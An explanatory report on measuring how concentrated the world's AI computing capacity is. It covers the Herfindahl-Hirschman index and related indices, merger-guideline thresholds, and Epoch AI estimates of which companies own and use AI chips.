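# Concentration indices for computing capacity: how to measure who holds the world's AI compute

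## What a concentration index is and how it applies to computing capacity

A concentration index is a single number that summarises how unevenly something is divided among its holders. Economists mostly apply them to sales, combining each firm's share of a market into one figure that is high when a few firms make nearly all the sales and low when many firms split them. The same arithmetic works for anything that can be divided into shares, including the computers that train and run AI models.

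A concentration index measures how concentrated the world's AI hardware is among the companies that hold it. If its inputs are chosen carefully, the index can be used to check whether the hardware is more concentrated than it was last year, or more concentrated than the supply of memory chips. The
 statement that a few companies hold most of the hardware may be true, but it is too vague for either comparison.

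### Compute and its units

In this report, compute (computing capacity) mainly means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These chips perform huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast network links. The companies with the largest data centre fleets, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. A hyperscaler may rent its machines to customers over the internet (the cloud business), use them for its own products, or do both.

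A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, so a count of FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can perform each second, a measure of speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. At that speed it would perform about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day (own calculation: 10^15 × 86,400 seconds), although real workloads run well below the peak. Shares of FLOP/s therefore describe the machines that companies hold on a given date, while shares of FLOP describe the work those machines did over a given period. A company whose chips all sit idle has a share of FLOP/s but no share of FLOP. Because chips differ so much, analysts often restate a fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed.

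### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The most widely used concentration index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, write each holder's share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

Here *N* is the number of holders and *s* is each one's percentage share. If four hypothetical providers held 40, 30, 20 and 10% of some stock of compute, the squares of their shares would be 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI would be their sum, 3,000. The HHI reaches its maximum of 10,000 (100 squared) when one provider holds everything, and is close to zero when thousands of providers each hold a tiny share.

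Squaring the shares gives larger holders more weight in the index. The provider with 40% has four times the capacity of the provider with 10%, but it adds sixteen times as much to the total. A plain concentration ratio, which is the combined share of the largest few providers, doesn't weight shares this way. The top-four ratio is 100% for these providers and would also be 100% if they each had a quarter of the capacity.

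The HHI divided by 10,000 is also the probability that two units of compute, each picked at random from the full stock, belong to the same provider. In the example, that probability is 30%.

An HHI of 3,000 is easier to picture when converted to an effective number of providers, which is the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same index. If *n* providers had equal shares, each would hold 100/*n* percent, and the HHI would be *n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*. The effective number is therefore 10,000 divided by the HHI. For the four invented providers, this is 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3, so they are as concentrated as 3.3 equal-sized providers would be.

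Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the HHI to compare concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. The effective numbers beside five of the results are this report's own calculations, made by dividing 10,000 by the HHI.

| Layer | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the most advanced AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
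| High-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted beside the processor) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography (machines that print the finest circuits) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

About a dozen providers supply the models, but the effective number is below nine because some are much larger than others. Three firms make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. Equal shares would give an index of 3,333, and the actual index is well above that. In packaging, one firm does close to 90% of the work, which contributes about 8,100 points. That is nearly all of the index, since a single rival doing all the remaining work would add only about 100 points.

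### Where the index came from

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, in work on international trade. He was studying how a large state could gain political power over smaller trading partners by becoming a customer or supplier they could not easily replace, and he needed to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. His version took the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The economist Orris Herfindahl used the sum without the root in a 1950 thesis on the American steel industry. In 1964, as Akimitsu recounts, Hirschman pointed out that his version came first, which is why the index carries both names. In 1969, Morris Adelman interpreted the reciprocal of the index as a number of equal-sized firms.

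The index began as a measure of dependence and only later became a tool for studying competition between sellers. Much of the interest in who holds AI compute is also about dependence.

### What regulators count as concentrated

The usual standard for judging an HHI of 3,000 comes from merger control, the process in which a competition authority decides whether two companies may combine. Authorities look at the HHI after the merger and at how much the merger raises it. When holders with shares *a* and *b* combine, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*². If the two smallest of the invented providers merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, from 3,000 to 3,400.

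In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice publish joint merger guidelines. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (Binns, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), a study of companies that track people across websites and apps, gives the thresholds from the 2010 edition. It writes market shares as fractions, so its index runs from 0 to 1, and its thresholds of 0.15 for a moderately concentrated market and 0.25 for a highly concentrated one correspond to 1,500 and 2,500 in the guidelines. The 2023 edition lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800, so a market with an index of 2,000 moved from "moderately" to "highly" concentrated without any change in its firms' shares.

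The lower threshold has remained in place under the new Trump administration, despite speculation that the agencies would withdraw the 2023 guidelines. According to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), the leaders of both agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025 that the guidelines would remain in effect. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told staff of the decision in a memorandum of the same date, *Merger Guidelines* (2025). Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, still describes the December 2023 guidelines, and Akimitsu, writing in August 2026, treats 1,800 as the current threshold.

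The European Commission (2026) adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026. They replace its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain or in neighbouring markets. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they apply to mergers that companies notify after 1 January 2027. The table takes its European figures from Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, which compares the old thresholds with those in the draft of 30 April 2026. The adopted text may differ from that draft.

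| Guidelines | HHI marks |
|---|---|
| United States, 2010 | Highly concentrated above 2,500 |
| United States, 2023 | Highly concentrated above 1,800 |
| European Union, 2004 (mergers between competitors) | Concern unlikely below 1,000; from 1,000 to 2,000 if the rise is under 250; above 2,000 if the rise is under 150 |
| European Union, draft of April 2026 (all mergers) | Concern unlikely below 1,000; from 1,000 to 2,000 if the rise is under 250; at any level if the rise is under 150 and the combined share is under 50% |

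Both European texts also treat a merger as unlikely to cause concern if the companies' combined share is below 25%.

The American and European thresholds are policy choices that serve different purposes, not rival estimates of one quantity. Under the 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger harms competition when it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The European figures are safe harbours, meaning conditions under which the Commission will probably not object. If two firms with 10% of the market each merge, raising the index by 200 to 1,900, the American agencies would presume that the deal harms competition, while the Commission would initially regard it as probably harmless.

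Regulators usually calculate concentration indices from each firm's revenue or unit sales in a defined market, meaning a group of products that buyers can substitute for one another, in an area where buyers can shop around. Sales don't measure how much compute a firm holds. A company that buys a hundred thousand chips and uses them only to train its own models has no share of compute sales, however large its share of compute. Binns and colleagues faced the same problem with tracking companies, whose power lies in how many people they can follow. They argue that a firm with little ability to track people might report high revenue while another with vast ability might not. They therefore kept the HHI but calculated it from shares of tracking capability instead of shares of sales.

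A compute index can use the formula from competition policy, but the 1,800 threshold does not automatically apply. The threshold's relevance to compute depends on whether concentration among providers implies market power.

### Whose capacity, in what unit, out of what total

Calculating a share requires deciding whose capacity to count, what unit to use, and what total to divide by. In an ordinary market study, sales records provide much of this information because they show the seller and the amount of money. Compute has no such records, so the analyst has to make these choices, and any of them can change the index by more than a large merger would. The variations below, calculated for this report, illustrate this with the four invented providers, whose HHI is 3,000.

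One company may own a data centre, another may operate the chips inside it, and a third may rent those chips for years. Suppose the smallest provider leases its entire 10% to the largest. If we count capacity under its owner, the index stays at 3,000. If we count it under its user, the shares become 50, 30 and 20%, the index rises to 3,800 and the effective number falls to 2.6, even though no chips have moved.

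An index figure is almost useless without a statement of who the holders are, because a holder can be a country as well as a company. Akimitsu gives the same score, 8,100, to advanced packaging and to the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. In packaging, the dominant holder is a single firm, whose board could decide to withhold supply. In rare earths it is a single country, which may contain any number of firms, so withholding supply would take a government or an agreement between producers.

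The unit matters just as much. Suppose the shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% come from counting chips, and the largest provider's chips are twice as fast as everyone else's. Measured by speed, the providers have 80, 30, 20 and 10 units out of 140, so the largest share rises to 57% and the index is 3,980. Binns and colleagues show that the choice of measure also matters in real data. Tracking on the web looked highly competitive when they counted the websites that carried each tracker and treated subsidiaries as separate firms, but it was just as concentrated as tracking in mobile apps when they gave more weight to popular sites and assigned subsidiaries to their parent companies. Their difficulty was that tracking has no standard unit of sale, whereas compute has too many plausible units: chips, operations per second, measured performance on real AI tasks, money and electricity.

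The index also depends on the total used to calculate the shares. If the four providers hold the entire stock, the index is 3,000. If they hold only half of a larger stock, and many tiny holders have the rest, each provider's share halves, its square falls to a quarter, and the index drops to 750. The effective number rises from 3.3 to 13.3. The choice of total has caused confusion in the study of ordinary markets. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally, and by Benkard and colleagues, who found that the median index in narrowly drawn product markets declined between 1994 and 2019.

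Akimitsu draws each boundary where substitution becomes hard. That seems right for lithography or high-bandwidth memory, which have few or no ready substitutes, but the boundary of AI compute is much less clear. The total could be every AI chip in the world, only the chips that outsiders can rent, or only those in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. A provider may have a dominant share of one of these totals and a very small share of another.

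## How the Herfindahl-Hirschman index behaves, and where other indices disagree

After choosing the holders, the unit and the total, an analyst has a list of shares. The HHI is one of many formulas that turn such a list into a single number, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same pair of lists in opposite orders. In 1977 the economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed seven criteria for choosing between formulas. Latreille and Mackley write in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms* that economists generally treat four of the seven as the most important. An index should rise when sales pass from a smaller firm to a larger one, rise when firms merge, and fall when a small newcomer enters. It should also be higher in one market than in another if the combined share of the largest firm, the largest two, the largest three and so on is bigger at every step in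 the first market.

The HHI meets all four criteria, and the proofs are short. The numerical checks below are this report's own calculations, and most of them use the four invented providers, which hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a stock of compute.

### How the index responds when shares change

The HHI depends only on providers' shares, so the total amount of compute does not affect it. If all four providers double their fleets, the index stays at 3,000. Figures from different years are therefore comparable even when the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. However, the HHI does not show how much compute anyone has, because 40 chips out of 100 and 4 million out of 10 million both count as a 40% share.

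Now suppose a provider with share *a* gains *d* percentage points from a provider with a smaller share *b*. The index changes by

$$(a+d)^2 + (b-d)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2d(a-b) + 2d^2$$

Both terms on the right are positive, so the index always rises. If the largest provider takes 5 points from the smallest, the index rises by 2 × 5 × 30 + 2 × 25 = 350. If it takes them from the provider with 30% instead, the index rises by 150, because the gap between them is smaller. The criterion about the largest one, two, three and more firms follows from this, since a series of such transfers can turn the less concentrated list into the more concentrated one.

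A merger is the largest possible transfer, in which the smaller provider gives up its whole share. Setting *d* equal to *b* gives 2*b*(*a* − *b*) + 2*b*² = 2*ab*, the merger formula from competition policy. The same formula gives the decrease from a break-up, so splitting the 40% provider in half would lower the index by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800, to 2,200.

Entry can lower or raise the index. If a newcomer takes a fraction *e* of the total and the existing providers shrink in proportion, the new index is the old one multiplied by (1 − *e*)², plus 10,000*e*². A newcomer with 10% lowers the index from 3,000 to 2,530, while one with 50% raises it to 3,250, even though the number of providers grows from four to five. The break-even point is *e* = 2*h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the HHI divided by 10,000, or 46% here. Hannah and Kay's criterion covers only newcomers smaller than the average existing firm,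 and the break-even share is always above that average, so the HHI meets it, but a single very large new fleet could still raise the index.

### How many holders, and how uneven

The HHI depends on the number of holders in a list and how unequal their sizes are. A convenient measure of this inequality is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the holders' sizes divided by their average size. It is zero when all holders are the same size.

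To separate the two facts, write the shares as fractions, so that they add up to 1 and average 1/*n* across *n* holders. Their variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}$$

Multiplying by *n* and rearranging gives Σ*s*² = 1/*n* + *n*σ². The CV is σ divided by 1/*n*, so *n*σ² is the same as CV²/*n*, and therefore

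$$\frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1 + \text{CV}^2}{n}$$

For the four providers, the shares have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.447 and its square is 0.2. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is (1 + CV²)/*n*, which gives 1.2/4 = 0.3, or 3,000 on the 10,000-point scale. Its reciprocal, *n*/(1 + CV²), is the effective number of providers, here 4/1.2, or about 3.3.

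Very different sets of providers can have the same HHI. Ten providers with equal shares have an HHI of 1,000, and so do 100 providers whose shares have a coefficient of variation of 3.

An exercise in Latreille and Mackley's paper shows how much the unevenness term alone can raise the HHI. Eight firms start at equal size, and in each period half the firms of each size double while the other half shrink by half. The HHI starts at 1,250 and rises to 1,700, 2,312 and 3,144 (own calculation from the firm sizes in the exercise). After three periods the eight firms are as concentrated as 3.2 equal ones, although none has merged or left and only chance determined which firms grew. A rising index for compute is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that large providers are shutting out small ones.

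The split between number and unevenness is less stable than the index, because *n* depends on how many small holders the list includes. Suppose 96 tiny providers share 1% of the compute equally, while the original four keep the other 99% in the same proportions as before. The number of holders rises from 4 to 100 and the CV from 0.45 to 5.3, but these changes almost cancel, so the HHI falls only from 3,000 to 2,940.

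Bajo-Rubio and Salas (2002), in *Inequality foundations of concentration measures*, proved that this kind of split holds for a whole family of indices proposed by Hannah and Kay, as well as for the HHI. For each index in the family, any change in concentration breaks down into a change in inequality and a change in the number of firms.

### The Hannah-Kay family

Squaring the shares is a choice. Hannah and Kay replaced the 2 with an adjustable exponent, α, and expressed the result as an effective number of firms:

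$$N_\alpha = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The shares are again fractions. The ecologist Mark Hill had introduced the same quantities in 1973 to measure species diversity, and they are also called Hill numbers. In *Entropy and Diversity*, a mathematical study of such measures, Leinster (2020) explains the formula as an average of rarities. For compute, each unit's rarity is 1 divided by its provider's share, so a unit in the 40% fleet has a rarity of 2.5 and a unit in the 10% fleet has a rarity of 10. *N* is the average rarity across all units, and α sets the type of average.

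| α | Kind of average | What it equals | Four invented providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | The number of holders | 4.0 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | The exponential of the entropy | 3.6 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 10,000 divided by the HHI | 3.3 |
| No upper limit | Minimum | 1 divided by the largest share | 2.5 |

At α = 1 the exponent 1/(1 − α) has no value, but as α approaches 1 the whole expression approaches

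$$N_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy from information theory. Here it measures how uncertain one would be about which provider holds a randomly chosen unit of compute.

If all holders have equal shares, the effective number is the number of holders, whatever the value of α. Otherwise, as Leinster proves, the effective number falls as α rises. Choosing α means deciding how much small holders should count. Leinster illustrates this with the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individuals are human, so the effective number is eight at α = 0 and barely above one at α = 2.

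Someone estimating how many organisations a reporting rule would have to reach needs a low α, since each small holder adds another organisation, while someone worried about losing the largest fleet needs a high α. The HHI, at α = 2, lies between these cases. Its sum of squared shares gives the chance that two random units have the same provider. The sum of cubed shares, at α = 3, gives the chance that three do, which is 10% for the invented providers.

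Leinster warns that with so many indices available, it is easy to pick, consciously or not, the one that best supports a conclusion. He recommends plotting the effective number against every value of α from zero upwards. If one list's curve lies above another's throughout, the first list is less concentrated at every α. If the curves cross, which list is more concentrated depends on α, and an honest report would have to give both answers.

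### Concentration ratios and the Gini coefficient

The top-four concentration ratio, another common measure, falls outside this family. It is easy to calculate because it needs data on only the four largest holders. But it fails the transfer criterion, since it doesn't change when share moves from one of the top four to another, or between smaller holders.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, is the average gap between two holders picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If the holders are ranked so that the largest is number 1, it is

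$$G = \frac{n + 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_i}{n}$$

where *i* is the rank. It is zero when everyone is equal and close to 1 when one of many holders has almost everything. For two equal providers the sum is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and *G* = (3 − 3)/2 = 0. For a hundred equal providers the sum is 50.5, and *G* = (101 − 101)/100 = 0. The HHI is 5,000 in the first market and 100 in the second. The Gini coefficient measures inequality alone, so the number of providers has no effect on it as long as they are equal.

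The Gini coefficient is therefore an unreliable index of concentration, and it can move in the wrong direction. If a fifth provider takes 5% of the compute from the four invented providers in proportion to their size, the HHI falls from 3,000 to 2,733, as it should, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.34 because there is now a small holder alongside the large ones. A merger can do the reverse, lowering the Gini coefficient while raising the HHI. In another of Latreille and Mackley's exercises, eleven firms have market shares of 38, 28, 13, 10, 5 and six times 1%, and the fifth-largest firm buys one of the smallest. The HHI rises by 10 points, the top-four ratio stays at 89%, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.61 (own calculation from those shares).

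The Gini coefficient can still be informative alongside the HHI. The Internet Society's *About the Market Concentration Data*, which describes how the organisation measures the market for website technology, reports both and gives the example of 100 providers, of which five have 16% each and the other 95 have 0.21% each. The HHI is 1,286 and the Gini coefficient is 0.72. (Recalculating from the stated shares gives 1,284 and 0.75.) The Internet Society argues that a reader who saw only the HHI would not realise that five providers control 80% of the market. But the effective number, 7.8, points to a handful of important providers. The HHI is misleading here only because the Internet Society calls any market with an index below 1,500 "competitive".

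### Two markets in opposite orders

Even if we leave the Gini coefficient aside, indices that meet Hannah and Kay's criteria can contradict each other. Suppose there are two compute markets. In market A, one provider has 40% and six others have 10% each. In market B, four providers have 22% each and a fifth has 12%.

| Measure (own calculations) | Market A | Market B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
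| HHI | 2,200 | 2,080 | A |
| Top-four ratio | 70% | 88% | B |
| Number of providers (α = 0) | 7 | 5 | B |
| Effective number from entropy (α = 1) | 5.7 | 4.9 | B |
| Effective number from the HHI (α = 2) | 4.5 | 4.8 | A |
| 1 divided by the largest share | 2.5 | 4.5 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.26 | 0.08 | A |

Market A has more providers than market B, but their shares are much less equal. By the earlier formula, the HHI is 1.54/7 for A and 1.04/5 for B. A ranks as less concentrated at low values of α, where its two extra providers matter more, and as more concentrated at high values, where its 40% fleet matters more. The ranking switches at an α of about 1.7, just below the HHI's value of 2. The ranking by concentration ratio also switches, because the top one or two providers have a larger share in A and the top three or four have a larger share in B.

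The disagreement reflects a real difference between the markets. In A, one company could withdraw 40% of the compute, while in B that would take two companies acting together. Withdrawing 80% would take five companies in A but only four in B. An analyst who fears a company acting alone should regard A as more concentrated, while one who fears collusion has reason to regard B as more concentrated.

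Such reversals are common in real data, at least in ecology. Leinster cites measurements of marine animals at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. Of the 120 pairs of sites, at least 53 change order depending on α.

### A trend that depends on the exponent

The choice of α can also reverse a trend. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) re-examined the widely reported rise in the concentration of American industries since 1990 in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They used a database of more than 74 million workplaces to calculate how employment in each industry was split between firms. They excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees because the database is unreliable for very small ones. The table gives the effective number of firms in the average national industry.

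| α | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (number of firms) | 941 | 1,111 | 1,086 | 1,106 |
| 1 (entropy) | 650 | 646 | 709 | 693 |
| 2 (HHI) | 46.8 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 28.0 |

At α = 2 the effective number fell by 40%, which agrees with earlier studies that relied on the HHI. At α = 1 it rose by almost 7% for the same firms, meaning that industries became slightly less concentrated. The average industry gained firms, which lowered concentration, but its largest employers also grew relative to the rest, which raised it. The result depends on how much weight an index gives to each change.

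Averaging across industries also requires choosing how to weight them. When Ahern and colleagues used a different weighting, which let them separate variation within industries from variation between them, the 1990 figure for α = 2 was 186.5 instead of 46.8. It still fell steeply, to 80.7 in 2020.

Ahern and colleagues prefer α = 1, which they call balanced because it gives equal influence to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares. They argue partly that the HHI has no special standing in economic theory. In many models of competition, any index in the family can be related to firms' power to raise prices, and in models where firms have different costs, total profit can vary while the HHI stays the same. This argument applies to compute as much as to employment.

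They also make a statistical argument. Firm sizes often follow a Pareto distribution, with many small firms and a few giants. In most realistic versions the variance is infinite, so an index built on squared sizes has no fixed value in the population the firms come from, and small samples give misleading results. In simulated samples of 25 firms, the effective number was almost 40% too high at α = 2 and less than 4% too high at α = 1.

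That matters less for compute, because an index of the world's AI chips describes a finite list of actual fleets, and the HHI of a finite list always exists. The main danger is that small fleets are missing from the list, and Ahern and colleagues note that such gaps distort the index most at low values of α. A mathematical balance between number and evenness also doesn't show that a policymaker should care about the two equally. The HHI remains a sensible choice for compute, as long as anyone who reports a trend also checks it at α = 1.

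Measured concentration also depends on which quantity is used. *Anatomy* measured employment, but *Business Concentration around the World*, a study of ten market economies from 1900 to 2020, found that the concentration of sales, net income and equity capital rose widely while that of employment mostly stayed stable. Data centres have few employees for their cost, so capital is probably a better guide than employment to how the concentration of compute has changed.

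### A test on the AI supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with real data on AI companies. Cen and colleagues started from 36 developers of AI models and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for reports of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents which organisations supplied, funded or worked with which others. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 of the extracted links by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

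The concentration figures are based only on established links between companies and measure each company's share of those links. The HHI values below are on the 0 to 10,000 scale.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 200 | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 540 | 18.4 |
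| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 360 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 260 | 38.2 |

Compute and hardware have the highest Gini coefficient (0.881) and the highest HHI (540) of the four. The Gini coefficient suggests extreme concentration, but the HHI is far below any threshold that would worry a competition authority.

Both figures are right. If all 740 companies had equal shares, the HHI would be 10,000/740, or 13.5. The actual index is 40 times as high, which means a CV of a little over 6 (own calculation from 740 × 0.054 = 1 + CV²). The Gini coefficient is high because a few dozen companies have many links and hundreds have hardly any. But the top tenth is 74 companies, enough to keep the HHI low. No company can have more than 23% of the links, because the square of its share would then exceed the index.

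The two measures also show opposite trends over time. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in the full network is increasing because the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI all show a rough upward trend. But a rising 1/HHI means a falling HHI, so by that measure the network has become less concentrated. HHI fell because the number of companies grew proportionally faster than the 1 + CV² term. Some of the growth in the number of companies may simply reflect wider press coverage of AI.

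These results are weak evidence of who holds compute, because the shares come from counting relationships instead of capacity. A small trial and a contract for a hundred thousand chips each add one link in the month they are reported, and a link counts again if the press reports it in a later month. A company that designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres may add no link. The search also covers companies close to the 36 model developers best, and relies mostly on sources in English. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that links do not measure market strength, and expect that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

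Link counts also combine buyers and sellers. Assuming each link counts once for each of the two companies it joins, as is usual in network analysis, no company can have more than half the total. If one chipmaker supplied all the other 739 companies in the compute network, with one link to each and no links between the others, it would be a monopoly, but its share would be 50% and the HHI would be about 2,500 instead of 10,000 (own calculation).

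## Whose capacity is counted: owners, operators, users and the total

Several companies can have a claim to the same chip, and "provider" could mean any of them. The owner holds legal title to the chip. The operator runs the data centre that houses it. The cloud company rents it to customers, and the user is the developer whose models run on it. When Meta trains a model on its own chips in its own data centre, it is the owner, operator and user, and there is no cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far run almost everything on other companies' chips.

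### One campus under four rules

OpenAI is the main user of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips there. The data centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI has no known stake in it. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026.

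| Rule | Who gets Abilene's 510,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Oracle |
| Operator | Crusoe, if this means the company that provides the building and power; Oracle, if it means the company that runs the machines |
| Cloud company | Oracle |
| User | OpenAI |

The operator is the hardest of the four to identify. Oracle tells investors that it leases the land, buildings and power for its data centres and spends its own capital mostly on the equipment inside, so the work of operating a site is split. The Abilene campus's name, Stargate, doesn't identify the operator either. It was also the name of a joint venture announced in January 2025, but that venture has no known stake in Abilene and appears to be largely defunct.

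In September 2025 the campus had about 1.6% of the AI compute delivered worldwide (own calculation: 250,000 of 16 million H100-equivalents), so reassigning it would barely change a world index. But cloud partners own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Long leases make it harder to decide whether to count capacity as the owner's or the user's. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, which the company disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Accountants often write off AI chips over about six years, so a five-year lease could cover most of a chip's working life, but an index based on legal title would still count the chip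 as the owner's.

### Epoch AI's two datasets

Epoch AI publishes one dataset on who owns AI chips and another on who uses them. The ownership dataset, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers the largest American hyperscalers and cloud companies, one AI developer (xAI, now part of SpaceX) and Chinese customers as a group. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, this dataset counts them as the cloud company's.

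Epoch AI has no fixed rule for joint ventures and assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It wants to describe which companies control compute, so "owner" in its dataset is closer to "controlling company" than to "holder of legal title". For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's two large data centres near Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the figures to value anyone's assets.

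The second dataset dates from September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. Each developer's total includes the compute it rents and whatever its parent company allocates to it, but not compute that the parent rents to outsiders. The estimates cover capacity available to a developer, including chips that are sometimes idle.

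The table combines the two datasets for the end of 2025. The shares are this report's calculations. The ownership column gives shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered, and the use column gives shares of the 16 million that were probably running.

| Company (and its AI lab) | Share by ownership | Share by use |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 25% | 10% |
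| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 12% | 6% |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI | close to 0 | 11% |
| Anthropic | close to 0 | 7% |

OpenAI goes from almost nothing to first place among the five, while Google's share falls by more than half. SpaceX's share rises slightly because the total is smaller and the company rents a little capacity.

The use column alone is not enough to calculate a world index, because 62% of running compute has no named user. Epoch AI (2026) chose the five developers because it believes they had the most compute, and it has not yet covered the leading Chinese developers.

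The user rule is also hard to apply when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, because the developer may have no power to move those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the companies' accounts to decide whether this compute counts as the developer's. Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran its models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. The two developers' totals therefore treat this compute differently, and the gap between them may be wider than it looks.

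### Do the leading developers use most of the world's compute?

Frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached this conclusion in May, before the full dataset was ready, by estimating each developer's compute separately and comparing the sum with the world total.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) by assuming that OpenAI's fleet matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. Company statements about SpaceXAI's data centres support an estimate of 615,000, though the figure in the dataset's documentation is 635,000.

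Anthropic's figure of 1.19 million is less reliable. It is derived from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported spending on compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The difference could be due to cheaper chips, growth late in the year, or an error in OpenAI's estimate.

The figures for Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (1.0 million) depend heavily on guesses about how their parent companies divide their computing capacity. DeepMind's interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

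The five medians add up to 6.1 million. The world total is uncertain too, because chips can take months to go from sale to use. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running. Google and Meta would then have had fewer working chips to give their labs, so the five would have had about 5.6 million, or 47%. Adding the high estimate for Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models would raise their share to 51% (own calculations from Epoch AI's inputs). "Probably less than half" is a fair summary, though the share is close to half if installation is slow.

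The finding may also be out of date. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its growth at fourfold a year. If two developers started with 20% of the stock and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

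### Meta and other captive fleets

A captive fleet is a fleet its holder keeps for its own use. According to Epoch AI, Meta had the largest clear example at the end of 2025, with about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and no cloud division. Perhaps half of the fleet served its AI lab, and much of the rest ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

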